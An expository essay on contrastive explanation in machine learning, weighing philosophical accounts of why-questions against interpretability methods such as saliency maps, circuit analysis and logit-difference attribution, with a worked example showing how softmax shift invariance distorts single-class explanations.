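# Should explanations of model decisions be contrastive between competing outputs?

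## The question and the concepts it needs

A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this output rather than that one?" The idea comes from philosophy, where Bas van Fraassen, Peter Lipton and others argued that people who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. It suits machine learning because models such as image classifiers and language models score every possible output and normally choose the one with the highest score. Yet many explanation methods list only what raised the winning output's score. Researchers disagree on whether such a list can explain the decision, or whether an explanation must also cover what lowered the winner's score and what kept its rivals' scores down.

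When a classifier labels a photograph "Siberian husky", a common form of explanation is a saliency map, a copy of the picture in which the regions that mattered most to the husky score are bright. If the dog's eyes, ears and fur are bright, that is useful to know, because bright snow behind the dog would have been a reason to distrust the label. But the map doesn't show whether the fur also raised the score for "Alaskan malamute", a similar breed, whether anything in the picture lowered the husky score, or why "malamute" scored lower than "husky".

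Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gave an extreme example in which two maps of one husky photograph, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", look essentially the same. Rudin argued that such maps show which parts of the image the network uses, but not how it uses them. Showing only the map for the correct label hides this problem. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, found the same problem with labels that were in real competition. Most of the five widely used methods they tested highlighted nearly the same regions for a classifier's top choice and its runner-up.

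A saliency map can also be right for one comparison and useless for another. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) separate "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not Shih-tzu?" They note that fur texture may well distinguish a husky from a Shih-tzu but is irrelevant to why the picture shows a dog rather than a cat. Without a stated comparison, the viewer has to guess which question the map answers.

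### How a model reaches a decision

Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, describe the standard design. The network turns the input into a long list of numbers, the vector $h$, which encodes the features it has extracted. ("Feature" can mean something in the input, such as a pixel or a word, or a pattern that the network computes from it.) Each class $i$ has its own list of weights $w_i$, and the product $z_i = w_i \cdot h$ is the logit, the raw score for that class. The class with the largest logit is the model's answer. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

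$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The softmax denominator includes every logit, so the probability of "husky" can rise just because the logit for "malamute" fell. The fact is the output that occurred, and the foil is the alternative it is compared with. The logit difference is the fact's logit minus the foil's, and it is positive exactly when the fact outranks the foil.

Language models work the same way, with tokens (words or pieces of words) in place of classes. The last layer produces one logit for each token that could come next (*Vocabulary Expansion of Large Language Models via Kullback-Leibler-Based Self-Distillation*, 2025), so each output has many rivals. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) put the number of possible tokens in the tens of thousands. Vocabularies have grown since. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model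 Card* (2025) gives 201,088 tokens, and *Incremental BPE Tokenization* (2026) lists 151,643 for the Chinese model Qwen-3 and 262,144 for Google's Gemma-3.

With so many candidates, "why this token?" combines several questions. Yin and Neubig gave GPT-2 the words "Can you stop the dog from", which it continued with "barking". Ordinary attribution methods tend to put the most weight on "from", which is partly right, since "from" rules out any verb without "-ing". But it doesn't rule out "crying" or "walking". The word "dog" matters when the foil is "crying", and "stop" matters when the foil is "walking".

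A language model outputs only the probabilities, and a separate step then picks a token, sometimes at random. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore distinguish the model from the system around it. The model's computation can explain why "barking" was likely, but not why a random draw selected it. Research on contrastive explanation generally ignores the draw and treats the ranking of scores as the decision.

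### Tools for taking a decision apart

Attribution divides a model's output among the things that influenced it. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers apply similar techniques to input features, training examples and internal parts of the model. For example, one can cover a patch of an image with a grey square and measure how the model's score changes, or compute the gradient, which is how fast the score responds to a tiny change in each feature.

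Many of these methods give each feature a positive or negative score, as Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021) observe in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, and a negative score shows that the feature counted against the winner. Other methods lose the sign. Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) point out in *Contrastive Concept Importance* that Sobol indices, an established way to rank visual concepts, are never negative. Williamson and colleagues designed the maps in *CASE* to be contrastive, but they too set negative values to zero before display. Even when a method keeps the signs, an attribution of the husky score doesn't show how each feature affected the malamute score.

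Other researchers study the network's internal parts. Language models are transformers, networks in which each token position has a vector that successive parts read from and add to. An attention head is a part that reads information from earlier tokens and writes it to the current position. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. The best-known example is in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), a study of GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary", and Wang and colleagues traced most of that behaviour to 26 heads.

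They did so partly by ablation, removing or neutralising a part to see what changes. The crude way is to set a head's output to zero. Wang and colleagues instead replaced it with the head's average output over similar sentences with unrelated names, because zero is an arbitrary value and later parts of the network may rely on the average. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) warn in *CircuitKIT* that switching from one form of ablation to another can reverse the ranking of methods for finding circuits.

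Such rankings are meant to measure faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it yields the same outputs as the model, and explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate steps also match the model's. An example from Rudin shows how an explanation can largely have the first without the second. Suppose a model predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history alone. Because both correlate with race in the data, a rule that cites race could reproduce most of the predictions, but it would misdescribe how the model reached each of them.

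### Three comparisons that share a name

The word "contrastive" covers at least three different comparisons in this literature.

The comparison between outputs holds the input fixed and compares the model's output (the fact) with an alternative output (the foil). Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, illustrates it with a classifier that recognises a crow. Beak, feathers, wings and feet are fair reasons for "crow", but they answer "why a crow instead of a magpie?" poorly because magpies have them too. A better answer would cite the magpie's white colouring.

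The comparison between inputs sets the original input against an altered one. A counterfactual explanation makes this comparison by stating how the input would have to change for the output to change. Yin and Neubig distinguish counterfactual from contrastive explanations, but not everyone does. In the logical tradition, *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) defines a contrastive explanation as a set of features whose values could change so that the classifier gives a different class. Any different class counts, so there is no particular foil.

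The comparison between internal states is between a normal run of the model and an altered one. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on one input, replaces the activity of a single part with its value on a contrasting input, and measures how much the output changes. Seth and colleagues call methods that need such input pairs "intrinsically contrastive". They mean a contrast between two runs, and a researcher could carry out the whole procedure while measuring the score of only one output.

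In practice, one experiment can compare both inputs and outputs. Wang and colleagues patched in activity from sentences with three unrelated names, then measured the effect on the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". That difference measures the model's score for "Mary" relative to "John", which the probability of "Mary" alone does not.

### Suppressing the winner and suppressing a rival

"Suppression" is ambiguous too, and the Mary and John circuit contains two kinds. Some heads, which Wang and colleagues named Negative Name Movers, lower the score of "Mary", the right answer and the name that ends up with the higher score. When the researchers patched over the direct effect of these heads, the logit difference grew. The S-Inhibition heads suppress "John" by steering the attention of the name-copying heads away from the repeated name, so "John" doesn't receive the support it otherwise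 would.

Models other than GPT-2 also suppress a rival output. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines models of 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters on sentences with a repeated name. In each model, the paper replaces every attention head in turn with that head's average output and selects the one whose replacement most weakens the preference for the correct name. All three selected heads attend strongly to the second occurrence of the repeated name and help by lowering that name's score. In the smallest model, over 93 percent of the head's attention goes to that occurrence.

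A list of what supported "Mary" leaves out both effects: the Negative Name Movers because their contribution is negative, and the lowering of "John" because it changes a different score. The list also omits competing-class evidence, which is whatever raised the score of an output that lost.

Visser and colleagues take the logit difference between a target class and a foil, and split each visual concept's contribution into its effect on the target's logit and its effect on the foil's. Their classifier often confuses "beagle" with "English foxhound", and several important concepts raise both logits, so much of their effect on the difference cancels. When the foil is "Rhodesian ridgeback", which is easier to tell apart from a beagle, more of the same concepts raise the "beagle" logit while barely raising the foil's or even slightly lowering it. A ranking of what matters for "beagle" alone doesn't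 show how these effects vary with the foil.

### Four claims, from weak to strong

People who favour contrastive explanation make claims of different strengths, and they sometimes present evidence for a weaker claim as if it established a stronger one.

1. Contrastive explanations are more useful to people. Jacovi and colleagues argue that a foil lets the explainer drop whatever both outcomes share: someone who asks why a firm hired one candidate rather than another need not hear about the degree they both hold. Only studies of people can test this, and it could be true of explanations that misdescribe the model.

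2. Contrastive explanations are more faithful. Here the test is to intervene on the input or the network and check whether the outcome moves as the explanation predicts. Elisha and colleagues object that most existing tests follow the score of a single class, and so cannot detect whether an explanation separates two.

3. An explanation that reports only support is incomplete. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues hold that an explanation should justify why the model rejected every alternative. Since nobody could read a hundred thousand such justifications, they propose ruling out groups in turn, as a doctor might first exclude bacterial diseases and then settle on one viral disease among several.

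4. A report of support alone does not explain the decision at all. Rudin comes near this in writing that saliency maps can be too incomplete to convey why the model predicted what it did. Visser and colleagues are milder: for them, attribution to a single class answers "why P?", which is a real question, only often not the one people have.

Supporting the claim of incompleteness requires cases in which suppression or rival evidence affected the outcome. Experiments alone cannot establish the strongest claim, because it depends on what counts as an explanation.

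### The case for explaining without a foil

The main opposing view is that one can fully describe a model's computation without naming an alternative. Ayonrinde and Jaburi develop this view by defining a mechanistic explanation as one that follows the causal process step by step, without gaps, from the input to the output probabilities. Their measure of explanatory faithfulness compares the intermediate activity the explanation implies with the model's actual activity at each layer, without reference to a foil.

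The way classifiers work supports this view. The network computes all its logits from the same vector $h$ in a single pass, and the husky logit depends only on that vector and the husky weights. The network therefore need not calculate husky against malamute separately, and a person can compare any pair of classes afterwards. A complete account of the mechanism would answer every contrastive question about the decision, whereas an explanation built around one foil may be of little use if the foil changes.

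Some philosophers deny that every why-question implies a comparison. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports the view that people sometimes ask about a plain fact out of curiosity and want an unbroken causal chain as the answer. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben, who doubted that causal explanations must be contrastive and thought that traditional theories could handle them even if they were.

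Another argument comes from logic. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* defines an abductive explanation as a smallest set of feature values that guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. Such a set rules out every other class without naming any of them. If a husky's eyes and muzzle were sufficient in this sense, it is hard to see what else someone asking "why husky?" would need to know.

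These arguments give only limited support to explanations that just list the features favoring an output. A complete account of the Mary and John sentence has to include the attention heads that lower "Mary" and those that suppress "John", so someone can reject the need for a foil and still agree that an explanation that reports only support is incomplete. The abductive argument allows an explanation to omit suppression only if it offers a guarantee instead, and a saliency map comes with no such guarantee. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on what the person asking intends to do with it. Someone trying to find out why a classifier keeps confusing beagles with foxhounds, for example, already has a foil in mind.

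## Philosophical arguments about contrast in explanation

The philosophical case for contrast starts from the observation that one event can call for different explanations, depending on what the person asking compares it with. In *Forms of Explanation* (1981), the philosopher Alan Garfinkel used a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton. Someone asks Sutton why he robs banks, and he replies, "That's where the money is." The questioner wanted to know why he robbed instead of making an honest living, but the reply explains why he robbed banks instead of corner stores. The story is apocryphal, as the essay *50 words for snow* points out, but the question can be read both ways.

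Garfinkel called the set of alternatives behind a why-question its "contrast space". Stephen Turner, in a review of *Forms of Explanation*, describes the case of Joe, who gets drunk and crashes his car. The physics of the crash (the tyres lost their grip and inertia carried the car through the guard rail) explains what changed from one moment to the next, but not why Joe crashed when other people who were just as drunk did not.

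Garfinkel concluded that nobody can give a full explanation of anything, because the possible contrasts are endless. Someone has to choose which contrast to explain, and a bad choice can do harm. Garfinkel's example was a medical journal article that recommended lobotomies for rioters. Its authors reasoned that since some people riot and others don't, the cause must be a difference between individuals. That comparison leaves out any condition that rioters and non-rioters share. Contrasting two outputs of a classifier can hide shared causes in the same way. If snow behind a dog raises the "husky" and "malamute" scores equally, an answer to "why husky rather than malamute?" will omit the snow, even though its influence is a reason to distrust both labels.

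### Van Fraassen's theory of why-questions

Bas van Fraassen (1980), in *The Scientific Image*, built a general theory on this idea. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" may ask why he ate the apple rather than some other fruit, or why he ate it rather than giving it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" answers the question about giving it back, but not the one about other fruit. Van Fraassen therefore defined a why-question by three components:

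$$Q = \langle P_k, X, R \rangle$$

The topic $P_k$ is the statement that needs explaining. The contrast class $X$ is a set containing the topic and its alternatives. The relevance relation $R$ specifies what sort of reason the questioner wants, such as a motive or a preceding event. Someone who answers "because $A$" claims that the topic is true, that every other member of $X$ is false, that $A$ is true, and that $A$ is relevant in the sense of $R$.

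For the husky photograph, the topic is that the model chose "husky". The contrast class might contain one other breed or every other label the model can assign. The relevance relation determines whether an answer should cite regions of the image, training examples or parts of the network. A saliency map fixes the relevance relation, because it highlights regions of the image, but it does not specify the contrast class.

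A good answer also has to favour the topic over its alternatives, but favouring is harder to define. Van Fraassen considered a proposal that the topic should be more probable, given the answer, than the members of the contrast class are on average. But almost everyone who takes vitamin C for a cold recovers, so "because of the vitamin C" would pass this test as an explanation of recovery even if the vitamin had no effect.

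Van Fraassen instead compared the probabilities before and after adding the answer to what one already knows. One of his examples has 1,000 possible outcomes. At first, outcome 1 and nine others each have a probability of 0.099, and the remaining 990 share 1 percent. After the answer, outcome 1 has a probability of 0.090 and each of the others has about 0.0009. The answer makes outcome 1 slightly less likely but leaves it about a hundred times as likely as any other.

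Van Fraassen holds that such an answer favours outcome 1. An explanation that listed only what raised the winner's probability would omit it, and a signed attribution of that probability would count it as evidence against the winner. The example shows that lowering the rivals' probabilities can be a reason why an outcome won. This argument concerns what may count as a reason, and only experiments can show whether neural networks ever decide this way. Van Fraassen was less sure of this part of his theory than of the rest, and declined to offer a formula for how strongly an answer favours the topic.

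An answer that favours the topic can still fail, because another answer can make it irrelevant. Suppose Janet is turned down by a university that admits a smaller share of women than of men. Her sex seems to favour rejection over admission. But each department admits men and women at about the same rate, and women tend to apply to the departments that reject more people. Once we know that Janet applied to history, her sex no longer favours rejection. An explanation of a model can fail in the same way, by citing a feature that tends to accompany the one the model used.

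Critics thought van Fraassen had left too much to context. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon argued that without constraints on relevance, his theory lets anything count as an explanation. Adding constraints, they said, would force him to accept something he denied, that explanatory power is an objective virtue of theories, separate from fitting the observations. Turner similarly worried that on Garfinkel's account, any explanation, however daft, might have some force in some contrast space.

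With a neural network, one can meet this objection by requiring that the cited reasons be causes of the output and testing by intervention whether they are. This requirement applies to the relevance relation, not the contrast class, so adding a foil to an explanation that cites the wrong causes doesn't make it faithful.

### Lipton's Difference Condition

Peter Lipton's paper "Contrastive Explanation" (1990) proposes a Difference Condition for answers to "why P rather than Q?" The condition requires "a causal difference between P and not-Q", so an answer must cite a cause of P and "the absence of a corresponding event in the history of ...".

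Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, applied the idea to paresis, a disease that develops in some people with untreated syphilis. If Smith had syphilis and Jones did not, Smith's syphilis explains why he rather than Jones developed paresis. If both men had syphilis, Smith's syphilis doesn't explain the difference, although it is still a cause of his paresis. This resembles a controlled experiment, in which researchers look for a cause among the differences between a case where the effect occurs and a similar case where it doesn't.

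Suppose that in the husky photograph, the thick fur raises the scores for "husky" and "malamute" equally, while the shape of the muzzle raises only the score for "husky". The fur is like the syphilis that both men had, because it contributed as much to the foil as to the fact. The muzzle meets the Difference Condition because it helped cause the label "husky" and nothing similar happened to the malamute score.

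The requirement that a "corresponding event" be absent is harder to apply to suppressive evidence. Suppose the dog's blue eyes have no effect on the husky score but lower the malamute score. The eyes helped decide between the two labels, so they are a cause of the final choice. Yet it is hard to say what corresponding event is absent on the malamute side, since the eyes affected only the malamute score.

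Lipton admitted that his idea of a corresponding event needed more work. A rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but there is no second thermometer in which the temperature stayed the same. The condition is easy to apply only when there are two actual cases to compare, like Smith and Jones. A classifier's decision partly resembles each example, since there is only one photograph but the network computes a score for every label, so one can compare the same feature's effect on each score.

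Lipton also did not specify what an explanation should include when there are several differences, some of which counteract others. This is normal in a network with thousands of features. The Difference Condition requires an explainer to find features that affect the fact and the foil differently, but provides no way to weigh them.

### Attempts to do without the contrast

*Explanation and determination* (2011) describes it as commonly accepted that most or all explanations involve contrasts. Khalifa points out that van Fraassen and Lipton agree on this even though van Fraassen was a leading critic of inference to the best explanation (accepting a hypothesis because it would best explain the evidence) and Lipton was a leading defender of it.

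Dennis Temple and others argued that contrastive questions are really ordinary questions, because "why P rather than Q?" just means "why P and not Q?" On this view, if P rules out Q, the "not Q" adds nothing, so whatever explains P also explains the contrast. Lipton called this the exclusion model and rejected it for several reasons.

The simplest argument is that fact and foil are often compatible. Smith and Jones could both have developed paresis, so we cannot explain why Smith rather than Jones fell ill by explaining Smith's illness and adding that it ruled out Jones's.

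Another reason is that changing the foil changes the answer, even when the outcomes exclude each other. Suppose Johnson wins a race held at high altitude. The altitude may explain why Johnson beat Christie, who runs badly in thin air, but not why Johnson beat Williams, who runs well in it, as Johnson does. If explaining Johnson's win were enough to explain every contrast, the altitude would explain both or neither.

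Explaining a contrast can also require less than a full explanation of the fact, or more. Syphilis can explain why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis, even though it is far from guaranteeing that Smith would develop it. In the thermometer example, a contrast can require more, because a derivation of the mercury's rise from physical laws would normally assume that the glass stays intact. Such a derivation may explain why the mercury rose rather than fell, but not why it rose rather than breaking the glass.

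These objections don't all apply to every classifier. Some systems attach every label whose score passes a threshold, so a photograph could receive both "dog" and "snow". Fact and foil are then compatible, and the exclusion model fails just as it does for Smith and Jones. If a classifier picks only one label, its outputs are mutually exclusive, which removes that objection but not the one about changing foils.

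With a single-label classifier, though, the reduction does little to help someone who wants to report only the evidence for the chosen label. The model chooses "husky" because "husky" scores higher than every other label, so a full explanation of the choice must cover the other labels' scores too. The question "why was the husky score so high?" can be answered without comparing labels. Much of the disagreement about saliency maps is about whether they explain the score or the choice.

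### Lewis on causal history

David Lewis limited the role of contrast in a different way. In *Causal Explanation*, he held that to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history. That history is long and complicated, and it doesn't depend on what anyone asks about it. A contrastive question picks out the part of the history that the questioner cares about.

Lewis thought a contrastive explanation should cite something that caused the fact but would not have caused the foil, had the foil occurred. His example was his visit to Monash University in 1979. An invitation from Monash explains why he went there rather than to Oxford, because it would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford. His wish to see good friends doesn't explain it, since he had friends in both places.

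Lipton replied with a case in which both universities send invitations. The Monash invitation still meets Lewis's test, since it would not have caused a trip to Oxford, but it no longer explains the choice. The same problem can arise with a classifier. Suppose the muzzle raises only the husky score, and the dog's heavy build raises only the malamute score, by the same amount. The muzzle meets Lewis's test but doesn't explain why the husky score is higher, because the build cancels its effect on the difference. Finding this out requires looking at the evidence for "malamute".

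This reply weakens Lewis's account of contrastive questions but not his account of plain ones. If some true information about causal history is enough for an explanation, an accurate map of what raised the husky score at least partly explains the decision. Lewis even allowed that an explanation need not name a cause. Anyone who says that a report of support explains nothing therefore has to reject Lewis's definition of explanation.

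Van Fraassen rejected the idea that causal information is an explanation in itself. He argued that someone who knew everything could answer any why-question, but that this knowledge would become an explanation only in relation to a particular question, just as a person is older only in relation to someone else.

Neural networks come unusually close to this imaginary case. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi note, researchers can read every weight in a model, repeat any run exactly and intervene at any point, and still not understand how it works. This supports van Fraassen's claim that complete information is not yet an explanation, but it doesn't show that a foil is what's missing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the network also needs a higher-level description, in terms of the features it represents and the algorithm it runs on them.

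### Questions that name no rival

Some explanations don't seem to involve a foil. The kinetic theory of gases explains Boyle's law, which relates the pressure and volume of a gas at a fixed temperature, but there is no obvious alternative to the law that anyone has in mind. Defenders of contrast can always save the claim that every explanation is contrastive by adding "rather than not", but this makes the claim much weaker because the phrase doesn't specify a particular alternative.

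The post *Different Senses of "Contrastive Explanation"* (2022) makes a similar distinction. "Why did my friend buy a house rather than not?" compares what happened with what might have happened instead, and the post treats this kind of contrast as part of the concept of explanation. "Why did my friend buy a house when I didn't?" compares two actual cases and is a further question. On this view, the concept of explanation requires an alternative to "the model said husky", but that alternative can simply be "the model didn't say husky".

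Lipton gave a practical reason for naming a specific foil. Asking why something happened often means asking what would have been different beforehand if it hadn't, and there are usually too many possibilities to list. A foil narrows them by holding fixed whatever the two cases share. If we ask why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, the answer is the drought, since India lacked food reserves in those years too. If we ask why India had a famine when other countries with a drought did not, the answer is its lack of reserves.

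In another of Lipton's examples, a car is belching black smoke and its owner receives a complete derivation of the smoke from the laws of nature. Many of the causes in the derivation also keep the car running, so removing one of them might stop the engine. It would be more useful for the owner to learn why the car is smoking rather than running normally. This is a strong argument for contrast in diagnosis, and it also applies to an engineer trying to stop a classifier from confusing two particular classes. But the example shows only that the contrastive answer is more useful for that purpose, not that the derivation fails to explain the smoke.

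Some contrastive questions have no answer. Van Fraassen thought physics can explain why a uranium atom decayed, but not why it decayed at this moment. The same goes for the random draw that sometimes picks a language model's next word. If only answers to "why this rather than that?" counted as explanations, the outcome of the draw would have no explanation, no matter how well we understood the probabilities.

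### Contrast within causation

Other philosophers have placed the contrast in causation itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* lists three versions. One, inspired by van Fraassen, contrasts the effect with an alternative, so that $c$ causes $e$ rather than $e^*$. Another, based on work by Christopher Hitchcock in the 1990s, contrasts the cause with an alternative, so that $c$ rather than $c^*$ causes $e$. Jonathan Schaffer's version (2005) contrasts both, so that causation relates four things. In *Trumping and contrastive causation* (2011), Hitchcock counts himself and Schaffer as defenders of a contrastive structure.

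The approach makes sense of claims such as "the gardener's nap killed the plants". The gardener's napping rather than watering the plants caused them to die, even though a nap by itself does nothing to plants. Weber and De Bal examined cases from genetics and physics and concluded that contrastive causation is useful in both fields, though in different ways. The orthodox view remains that causation relates only a cause and an effect. Its defenders treat the contrasts as a matter of how people talk about causes.

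Whichever side is right, experiments on neural networks already specify an alternative to the cause. An ablation, for example, measures the effect of an attention head's actual output relative to whatever the researchers replace it with.

Under Schaffer's theory, a claim about what caused the husky score would need an alternative to that score, but the alternative could be a lower husky score. The claim that the fur caused the score to be high rather than low is contrastive, and it doesn't mention malamutes. So even if all causation is contrastive, it doesn't follow that every explanation of a model must compare two of its outputs.

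### From people's questions to explanations of models

Tim Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (preprint 2017, journal version 2019) did much to bring these ideas into AI research. It drew on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Its first major finding is that explanations are contrastive, meaning that people ask why one thing happened instead of another, even when they don't state the alternative.

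The survey illustrates this with an imaginary system that classifies arthropods. Spiders have eight legs, eight eyes and no wings, beetles have six legs, two eyes and two wings, and flies have six legs, five eyes and two wings. The system can explain why it classified an image as a spider instead of a beetle by citing the eight legs. To explain why it classified an image as a fly instead of a beetle, it would have to cite the number of eyes, because both have six legs.

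*Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) defined the idea formally, using structural causal models. In these models, equations determine the value of each variable from the values of others, and one can set a variable by hand and calculate what follows. The paper defined a contrastive cause as a pair of different settings for the same variables. The first is the actual setting, which is part of what caused the fact. The second would be part of what caused the foil in a hypothetical situation where the foil occurs. For the spider and the beetle, the pair might be eight legs and six legs. A companion definition covers questions about two actual cases, such as why the system called one image a spider and another a beetle.

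The definition removes some of the vagueness in Lipton's condition, since the "corresponding event" is another value of the same variable. It also handles the thermometer case, because the comparison can be hypothetical. But someone still has to choose the variables, and the answer depends heavily on that choice. Counting legs gives a short answer, while treating every pixel as a variable could give a pair with thousands of entries. Methods that search for the smallest change that flips a decision are meant to keep such answers short. The definition also doesn't weigh differences that push in opposite directions.

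Miller's survey provides good reason to think that an explanation written for people should address the alternative they have in mind. It doesn't show that every explanation of a model must be contrastive, because Miller limited it to "everyday" explanations, in which someone explains a particular event to another person, and described explainable AI as a problem of interaction between people and machines. A developer who wants to reproduce a model's computation isn't explaining an event to another person.

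Another of the survey's findings shows why the inference fails. People select a few causes out of many, and cognitive biases influence which ones they pick. If explanations of models had to share every feature of explanations between people, they would have to be biased too, which nobody wants. So the way people explain things should become a requirement for models only if there is a further argument that the habit is worth copying. There is such an argument for contrast, since an answer that ignores the foil may fail to answer the question, but it applies only when somebody has asked a contrastive question.

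The person's foil may also have played no part in the model's decision. In Miller's imaginary dialogue, the user objects that an octopus can have eight legs too, and asks why the system didn't choose "octopus". The system replies that it only classifies arthropods. It has no score for "octopus" that the image could have raised or lowered. Even when the foil is one of the model's labels, it may have scored far below the runner-up, and the person would then learn little from the answer about how close the decision was.

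### Mechanistic explanation and the choice of question

Philosophers of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, have recently distinguished what makes an explanation valid from what makes it the best one for a given person. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a valid explanation must trace the model's computation without gaps, refer to things that really exist inside the model, and make predictions that could turn out false.

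The ban on gaps doesn't mention a foil, but it excludes some explanations that list only the factors supporting the output. The softmax makes the probability of "barking" depend on the logits of other words, so a causal account of why "barking" was probable would have a gap if it left out whatever lowered those logits. The rivals belong in the explanation because they are part of the mechanism, whether or not anyone asked about them.

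The best explanation depends on the interpreter's concepts and aims. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly can accept less detail than someone who wants a guarantee about its behaviour. This is close to Lewis's view that the causal facts are fixed and the question determines which of them are relevant. It is also compatible with Garfinkel's and van Fraassen's views, because a foil is one way of stating what the interpreter wants to know. A safety engineer might ask why a model complied with a request rather than refusing it, while a researcher studying grammar might compare two forms of a verb in the same model.

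An explanation can address the right question and still be false. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites two research teams whose explanations of the same model on the same algorithmic task both appeared valid but described contradictory mechanisms. The paper recommends choosing between such explanations by virtues such as simplicity and success in predicting new observations. Stating a foil would clarify what both teams were trying to explain, but it would not show which mechanism the model uses.

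Philosophical argument can establish that the question "why husky rather than malamute?" is about both scores, and that an answer about the husky score alone is incomplete. If a gradient method attributes the choice to the muzzle and an ablation attributes it to the ears, both answers have the right form, and only further tests on the network can show which is correct.

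## What the arithmetic of class scores shows

The philosophical case for contrastive explanations depends on what people ask, but a separate argument comes from how classifiers turn scores into decisions. Softmax and picking the highest score both depend only on the differences between logits. Adding the same amount to every logit can therefore change the explanation of any single logit while leaving every probability and decision the same.

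### A worked example

A hypothetical image classifier has three labels ("husky", "wolf" and "flute") and can detect three features: pointed ears, snow and blue eyes. Each feature has the value 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent, and each feature that is present adds a fixed amount to each logit. The photograph in this example has all three features.

| | Husky | Wolf | Flute | Husky minus wolf | Husky minus flute |
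|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ears | +3.0 | +3.0 | −1.0 | 0 | +4.0 |
| Snow | +1.0 | +2.0 | 0 | −1.0 | +1.0 |
| Eyes | +1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +2.0 | +1.5 |
| Total | 5.5 | 4.5 | −1.0 | +1.0 | +6.5 |

Softmax turns these logits into probabilities of about 73.0 percent for "husky", 26.9 percent for "wolf" and 0.1 percent for "flute".

The logits are plain sums, so each feature's contribution to the husky score is indisputable. A report of supporting evidence would list the ears first. Yet if we remove the ears, the husky logit falls to 2.5 and the wolf logit to 1.5, and "husky" still wins. If we remove the eyes instead, "wolf" wins by 5.0 to 4.0. Snow also counts as support for "husky", but removing it raises the probability of "husky" to about 88 percent, because snow adds twice as much to the wolf score as to the husky score.

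The comparison with "wolf" accounts for all of this. The ears contribute nothing, the snow counts against "husky", and the eyes contribute +2.0, of which 0.5 comes from lowering the wolf score. An attribution of the husky logit alone would miss that 0.5, without which "husky" would still have won, but by half the margin. In the comparison with "flute", the ears are again the largest contributor, at +4.0.

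### Adding the same amount to every score

Let $g(x)$ be any function of the input $x$, and add it to every logit. The softmax becomes

$$\frac{e^{z_i+g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+g(x)}}=\frac{e^{g(x)}e^{z_i}}{e^{g(x)}\sum_j e^{z_j}}=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}=p_i$$

so the probabilities don't change, and neither does the order of the logits. This property is shift invariance. The function can depend on the input in any way at all, provided it is the same for every label.

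If $g$ is 10 times the snow feature, the logits for this photograph become 15.5, 14.5 and 9.0. The probabilities don't change for this photograph or any other, with or without snow. But snow now contributes 11.0 to the husky logit, compared with 3.0 for the ears, so it looks like by far the main reason for the label. If $g$ is −2 times the snow feature, snow contributes −1.0 and looks like evidence against "husky". The last two columns of the table are identical in all three versions.

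Since a shift can change the sign of a contribution, it can also change which features are left out by a method that keeps only positive contributions. The heatmap method Grad-CAM++ (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) uses only positive gradients, so it could discard different features in two classifiers that agree on every image.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, concluded that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own" and may reveal little about how a classifier tells classes apart. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, demonstrated the problem on the image classifier VGG19 using Grad-CAM, which draws a heatmap from the activity in a late layer, weighted by its effect on a class score. To every logit they added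 10 times the summed activity at the top-left position of the last pooling layer. The classifier's output probabilities stayed the same, but the heatmaps for a soccer ball, a maze and a dog all moved to the top-left corner. Heatmaps computed from the probabilities did not move. Lerma and Lucas warn that someone could alter a published model this way and that users would find it hard to notice.

Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, proved a more general result for HiResCAM, a related method whose heatmap values add up exactly to the logit. One can add any pattern whatsoever to the heatmaps of all classes without changing the prediction. The difference between two classes' heatmaps is immune to this, and the differences together determine the probability:

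$$p_i=\frac{1}{\sum_j e^{-(z_i-z_j)}}$$

For the husky this gives $1/(1+e^{-1}+e^{-6.5})$, or 73.0 percent. The husky logit of 5.5 alone is compatible with any probability between 0 and 1.

An ordinary network could also contain a term like the artificial one in the VGG19 demonstration, because training does nothing to keep it out. The usual training loss pushes each logit by the gap between the predicted probability and the correct one. These pushes sum to zero across all the labels, so the loss puts no pressure on whatever the logits have in common.

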